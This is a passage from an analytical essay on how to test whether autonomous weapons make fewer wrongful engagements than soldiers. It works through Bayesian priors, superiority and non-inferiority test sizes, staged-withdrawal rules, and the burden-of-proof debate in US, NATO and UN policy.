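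According to *Trusta* (2023), armed forces already use safety cases to evaluate weapon systems. Published examples for autonomous weapons are hard to find, if there are any, though armies may well keep theirs secret. The nearest published work is generic. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers outline arguments that a developer could fill in, but no evidence about any particular machine. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) notes that assurance cases have succeeded for systems with clearly defined operating contexts and a human operator to fall back on. An autonomous weapon by definition has no such operator, and an enemy will try to make its operating context unpredictable.

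### A belief worth 2,000 engagements

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine a design argument with trial results. The assessor first states how plausible each possible error rate is (the prior), then updates those beliefs using the results (the posterior).

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean run is worth to someone with no prior knowledge, whom they represent as finding every failure rate equally plausible. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance that the next *m* hours will also be clean is

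*n* / (*n* + *m*)

When *m* equals *n*, this is one half, so it takes a billion failure-free hours of testing to give an even chance that the next billion will be failure-free. By the same formula, a weapon with 300 error-free engagements has a 50% chance of making no errors in the next 300 and a 9% chance of making none in the next 3,000.

They admit that this picture of ignorance is rather unrealistic, and other choices of prior give different answers. One common alternative raises the 50% figure to 71% and the 9% figure to 30%, but neither comes near the levels that aviation needs. They also suppose that an observer with some faith in the developers tests a program for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. The prior they work out for this observer already gave it a 46% chance, so the test raised the figure by four points.

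A weapon's assessor might hold a prior worth 2,000 error-free engagements, meaning the same belief as someone who began in ignorance and then saw 2,000 engagements without an error. After *n* error-free engagements, the probability that the error rate exceeds *b* is about e^(−*nb*). This gives the rule of three again, so before the trials begin, the assessor's 95% upper bound on the error rate is already 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

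| Evidence | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that the next 300 engagements are clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior alone | 0.15% | 87% |
| Prior and 300 clean trials | 0.13% | 88% |
| 300 clean trials alone | 1% | 50% |

Almost all of the confidence comes from the prior. If the evidence behind it came from an older version of the software or a different kind of battlefield, and should count only a tenth as much, the bound after the trials would be 0.6%.

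A strong prior can also hide evidence of a high error rate. Suppose the weapon makes three errors in 300 trials. The trials alone give an error rate of about 1%, with an upper bound of 2.6%. Including the prior lowers that bound to 0.34%. But under that prior, three or more errors would occur in only about one in 450 sets of 300 trials, so the sensible response is to doubt the prior before combining it with the trial results.

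### Limiting what the prior may assume

A full prior assigns a plausibility to every possible error rate, and no engineer knows enough to do that. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor states only the lowest failure rate the technology could possibly reach and how confident they are that the system has met its engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the tests.

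Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a weapon errs no more than once in 10,000 engagements, and wants to be 95% sure that it errs less than once in 1,000. After a clean run, the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 10,000. It puts the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where a clean run is the weakest evidence against an unacceptable weapon. With *θ* for the initial confidence, *ε* for the goal and *p* for the limit, the confidence after *n* clean engagements is

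*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Solving for *n* shows how much the initial confidence saves:

| Initial confidence that the goal is met | Clean engagements needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | none |

Counting alone takes 2,995 engagements. An assessor who starts with a 50% probability that the weapon is good enough needs more than that, and one who starts at 95% has reached the conclusion before the first trial. The comparison is loose, because the 95% in a counting test is not the probability that the weapon is good enough.

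Cars show the same pattern on a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues suggest a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is 90% sure that a fleet meets this goal, the formula requires 69 million miles without a death to show that the fleet is safer than people, against 275 million by counting. If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 1.6 billion miles, against 435 million by counting. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at the lowest rate allowed, which they illustrate with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death is so unlikely at that rate that even one is strong evidence that the fleet misses the goal. They conclude that prior knowledge can help a great deal where the design justifies strong expectations, but that some targets will remain too high to verify.

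*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that one mile is independent of the next. It also rules out any prior that allows for fault-free driving software, because driving software relies on imperfect machine learning. In its example comparing a fleet with average drivers, confidence can still approach certainty after some failures, but consecutive failures require more miles than the same number spread out.

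Zhao and colleagues would base the initial 90% on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be sound in long use. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for calculating such a probability. Starting from ignorance, if all *n* of a developer's earlier products met the standard, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successes give 86%, and eight give 90%. To establish that eight earlier weapons had each met a goal of one error in 10,000, an army would have needed about 30,000 confirmed error-free engagements with each.

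Splitting the error into its causes can provide confidence with less data. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, model a car accident as a road hazard that the car fails to perceive or handles badly, and estimate many of the probabilities from ordinary driving data. Suppose one vehicle in 50 that a weapon sees is a civilian lookalike and its recogniser mistakes one lookalike in 20 for a target, so that it misjudges one vehicle in 1,000. Measuring each share to within 20% would take about 4,700 sightings and 1,800 staged lookalikes. Measuring the combined rate directly, with the precision those two measurements give together, would take about 48,000 sightings. But the enemy can change the share of vehicles that are lookalikes, as with the snow-covered tractors.

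## Which side must prove its case, and to what standard

Suppose a weapon has carried out 300 engagements and investigators have confirmed that one was wrongful. Soldiers doing the same task err in 1% of engagements, so they would have made about three errors. The weapon looks better, but a weapon with the soldiers' error rate would make at most one error in 300 engagements about 20% of the time. Whether an army uses the weapon then depends on whether it requires proof that the weapon is better than soldiers before allowing it, or proof that it is worse before banning it.

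With 300 engagements at the 5% significance level, only zero errors would show that the weapon is better than the soldiers, and only seven or more would show that it is worse. With one to six errors, each army would keep the policy it started with. The cautious army would have a 78% chance of rejecting a weapon that halves the soldiers' error rate, and the permissive army would have a 61% chance of keeping one that doubles it.

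### The positions and their evidence

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long predicted that robots will eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, and Heller makes a legal case for the same prediction. Heller's evidence is decades of psychological research on how people misjudge danger, and the rapid improvement of sensors and AI. The research bears on the human error rate, but a comparison also needs the machine's error rate. Heller mentions the Russian Lancet and Ukrainian Punisher drones as weapons with a fully autonomous mode, but says in a footnote that it is unclear whether either has ever been used that way. He also gives no date for his prediction, so a weapon that fails a trial doesn't refute it. The prediction is a reason to keep developing such weapons, but it cannot justify fielding any particular one.

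Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they make war easier to start, because fewer people die. If a machine halved the error rate but its army carried out three times as many engagements, wrongful engagements would rise by 50%, and more civilians would come under attack despite the lower error rate.

Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, puts the burden of proof on manufacturers and the services that buy their weapons. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) she writes that a weapon used against moving or newly discovered targets should have to "prove it is significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". If it did, she believes armies would be obliged to use it. She also wants to end the American practice of shielding manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

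Her main example of human error dates from 1994, when American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the shootdown. The accident shows how badly people can fail, but not how often. For machines, she cites the Tomahawk cruise missile, which she considers much more accurate than a pilot against well-mapped buildings. But the missile's accuracy is in reaching a point that a person has chosen. In 1999 an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, and a Tomahawk with the same coordinates would have hit it too.

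Cummings's standard amounts to a superiority test, which requires about 2,000 engagements if soldiers err 1% of the time and the machine errs half as often. She concedes that engineers do not know how to test learned software for possible errors. She opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, but until testing improves, her standard would keep most of them out of service, except those aimed at fixed, mapped targets. If software keeps learning after it enters service, its certification "may lose its certainty" in conditions the tests did not include, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. An army could avoid this by freezing the software, but then the weapon could not adapt to the enemy.

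The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch supports, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Learned software can be unpredictable. A few failures can show that one weapon is unsafe, as the Patriot's two shootdowns did in 2003, but not that every future design will make more errors than soldiers. Critics don't need to prove that if the burden of proof lies with the weapon's supporters, so the two sides argue a lot about who bears it.

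Some critics object to autonomous weapons on principle. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, held that a machine cannot do justice to the decision to use force, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Heller replies that the weapon makes no decision, because people set the rules by which it selects targets. Error rates cannot settle that disagreement, since someone who shares Heyns's view could accept that a machine errs half as often as soldiers and still want to ban it.

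A more limited position is to accept autonomous weapons only for tasks such as missile defence. Cummings gives the usual reason, that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to react to what they see. Where people are too slow to do the job at all, there is no human performance to compare against, and the alternative is to let some missiles land. The Patriot shootdowns suggest a limit to this argument, since the case for automatic fire is much weaker when almost everything on the radar is friendly.

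### A margin for being worse

An army that wants autonomous weapons for their speed might accept one that is no worse than soldiers. A non-inferiority test requires it to state how much worse would still be acceptable. With a margin of 20%, the test has to rule out an error rate of 1.2*h* or more, so 1.2*h* replaces *h* in the formula for the superiority test:

n = (1.645√(1.2h) + 0.842√m)² / (1.2h − m)²

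| Machine's true error rate | Engagements to show it is at most 20% worse | Engagements to show it is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as soldiers | 175/*h* | no number is enough |
| 20% lower | 41/*h* | 144/*h* |
| 50% lower | 11/*h* | 20/*h* |

The figure of 11/*h* comes from the exact Poisson calculation, while the formula gives about 12/*h*. If soldiers make errors in 1% of engagements, a machine that halves their error rate needs 1,100 engagements instead of 2,000. A machine that only equals them needs 17,500 engagements, more than most wars could supply for one version of a weapon. The test is easy to pass only for machines that are clearly better than people, although it is meant to admit machines that are merely as good.

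A wider margin makes the test much easier. The next table is for a machine that equals soldiers who err 1% of the time.

| Margin | Engagements needed | Extra wrongful engagements it tolerates per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65,900 | 10 |
| 20% | 17,500 | 20 |
| 50% | 3,260 | 50 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 |

Whoever sets the margin decides how many additional attacks on the wrong people are acceptable in exchange for a shorter test. A doctor can justify a slightly less effective new drug if it spares the same patient a side effect. An army that uses an autonomous weapon gains advantages such as speed and safety for its soldiers, but the additional errors mostly harm civilians in the place it attacks. This is a good reason not to let the army set the margin alone. One check would be to ask whether its government would accept the same margin for an enemy's weapon used near its own towns.

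For every new weapon, the margin also has to be measured against soldiers. If the first weapon could be up to 20% worse than soldiers, and each later one up to 20% worse than the one before, the fourth could have an error rate about 2.07 times that of soldiers (1.2⁴).

Uncertainty about the human benchmark can matter more than the margin by which a machine may exceed it. In Iraq, 0.64% of strikes killed civilians by the official count and 20% by the ground survey. A machine allowed a rate up to one-fifth higher than the human one could kill civilians in 0.77% of strikes under the official benchmark and in 24% under the survey's.

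### Choosing the smaller expected harm

Significance testing treats one kind of mistake as worse than the other. An assessor could instead estimate the harm from each choice and pick the less harmful one. After one error in 300 engagements, an assessor who had initially considered every error rate equally plausible would expect an error rate of 2/302, or about 0.66%. Over the next 10,000 engagements, that means about 66 wrongful attacks, compared with 100 by soldiers. Fielding the weapon therefore has the lower expected harm, even though the weapon failed the superiority test.

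That estimate assumes the next engagements will resemble the first 300. The M85 bomblet failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as in Norwegian trials. If the 300 engagements took place on a test range, the error rate in war could also be ten times higher. Fielding the weapon then has the smaller expected harm only if the chance of that is below about 6%. The choice depends mostly on how well the trials represent war, which the 300 engagements cannot show.

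Estimates of expected harm also depend on whose losses they include. An army that counts its own soldiers' lives could choose a weapon that attacks more civilians, and its opponent would calculate the harm differently. The calculation is easier in missile defence, because letting a missile through does obvious harm.

An army could limit the harm of a wrong estimate by fielding the weapon in stages and withdrawing it if errors reach a set number. Suppose soldiers err in 1% of engagements, and the army withdraws the weapon if it makes four errors in its first 100 engagements, eight in its first 300 or 18 in its first 1,000. The table gives the chance that the army will have withdrawn the weapon by the end of each stage.

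| Weapon's true error rate | By 100 engagements | By 300 | By 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, same as soldiers | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 2% | 14% | 30% | 73% |
| 5% | 73% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 5%, but investigators detect only 30% of errors | 7% | 12% | 30% |

The rule quickly withdraws a very bad weapon and rarely withdraws one that is as good as soldiers. But passing all three stages doesn't show that a weapon is better than people, since one that made 17 errors in 1,000 engagements would still be in service. If only 30% of errors are detected, a weapon that makes about 50 wrongful attacks where soldiers would make ten would pass all three stages 70% of the time. The rule could also act too late when errors come in clusters, because one launch of a swarm with a software flaw could exceed the limit many times over before anyone reviewed the results.

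A further objection is that the people at risk have not agreed to the trial. Patients in a drug trial consent and can leave, whereas civilians near a new weapon may not know that a trial is under way. People on American streets did not individually agree to share the road with driverless cars either, but they can call the police or claim compensation if a car hits them.

Defenders of staged fielding can answer that civilians did not agree to soldiers' errors either, and that withholding a weapon that probably makes fewer errors also puts them at risk. This answer is sound if the weapon replaces soldiers in attacks that would happen anyway. But if the weapon lets the army carry out attacks it would otherwise not attempt, the answer fails, because civilians near those targets would face no attack without it.

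American policy on defence against drones now places part of the burden of proof on anyone who refuses approval. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, and many of the systems it covers are not autonomous weapons.

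### What the rules ask for

None of the main American, British or NATO rules requires comparing autonomous weapons with people. They deal with human control or with the weapon's own reliability.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) puts the initial burden of proof on those who want the weapon. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected enemy countermeasures can require a new review. The chance of unintended engagements must fall to "acceptable levels". The directive gives no number for these levels, but it states that reaching them does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets.

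The burden is lighter for some weapons. Supervised systems that target materiel, such as missiles, to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the department has since issued it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which again is a standard for the machine alone. Hegseth has ordered the department to prepare a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, and the Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires by the 2028 fiscal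 year, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Congress may add requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would put the review process into law and require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply much of the data that a stopping rule needs, though not the soldiers' error rate. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The same year's Pentagon budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

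Other standards concern the role people play. The British defence ministry requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A weapon could meet or fail any of these standards whether it made more or fewer errors than soldiers.

The UN talks have produced no binding standard. The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons now has until 2028 to draft an instrument, and will also recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted a treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a proposal and the burden falls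 on those who want new rules. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime. The expert group's draft of June 2026 asks for "adequately" reliable functions but gives no benchmark to compare them with.

Officials have been cautious about what current AI can do. In November 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said of AI-generated targets, "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things", and insisted on human judgement "at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He was talking about choosing targets during planning, not about weapons that select their own, but the directive makes his office responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

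Anthropic has taken the clearest position among AI developers. In early 2026 it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, Liang reports. The Pentagon had decided in January that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and it later labelled the company a national security threat. The dispute was partly about who carries the burden of proof, since Anthropic's terms would keep its models out of these weapons by default, while the Pentagon's policy would allow any use the law doesn't forbid.

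Armies are not waiting for an agreed standard. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Homeland Security News Wire reports that it carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. If its software selected the civilians as targets, this was a wrongful engagement by an autonomous weapon. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of engagements by other such drones, which only Russia might know.

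Even American programmes may not collect the data that staged fielding needs. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon division in charge of its responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the department's 64 planned measures for responsible AI were incomplete in April.
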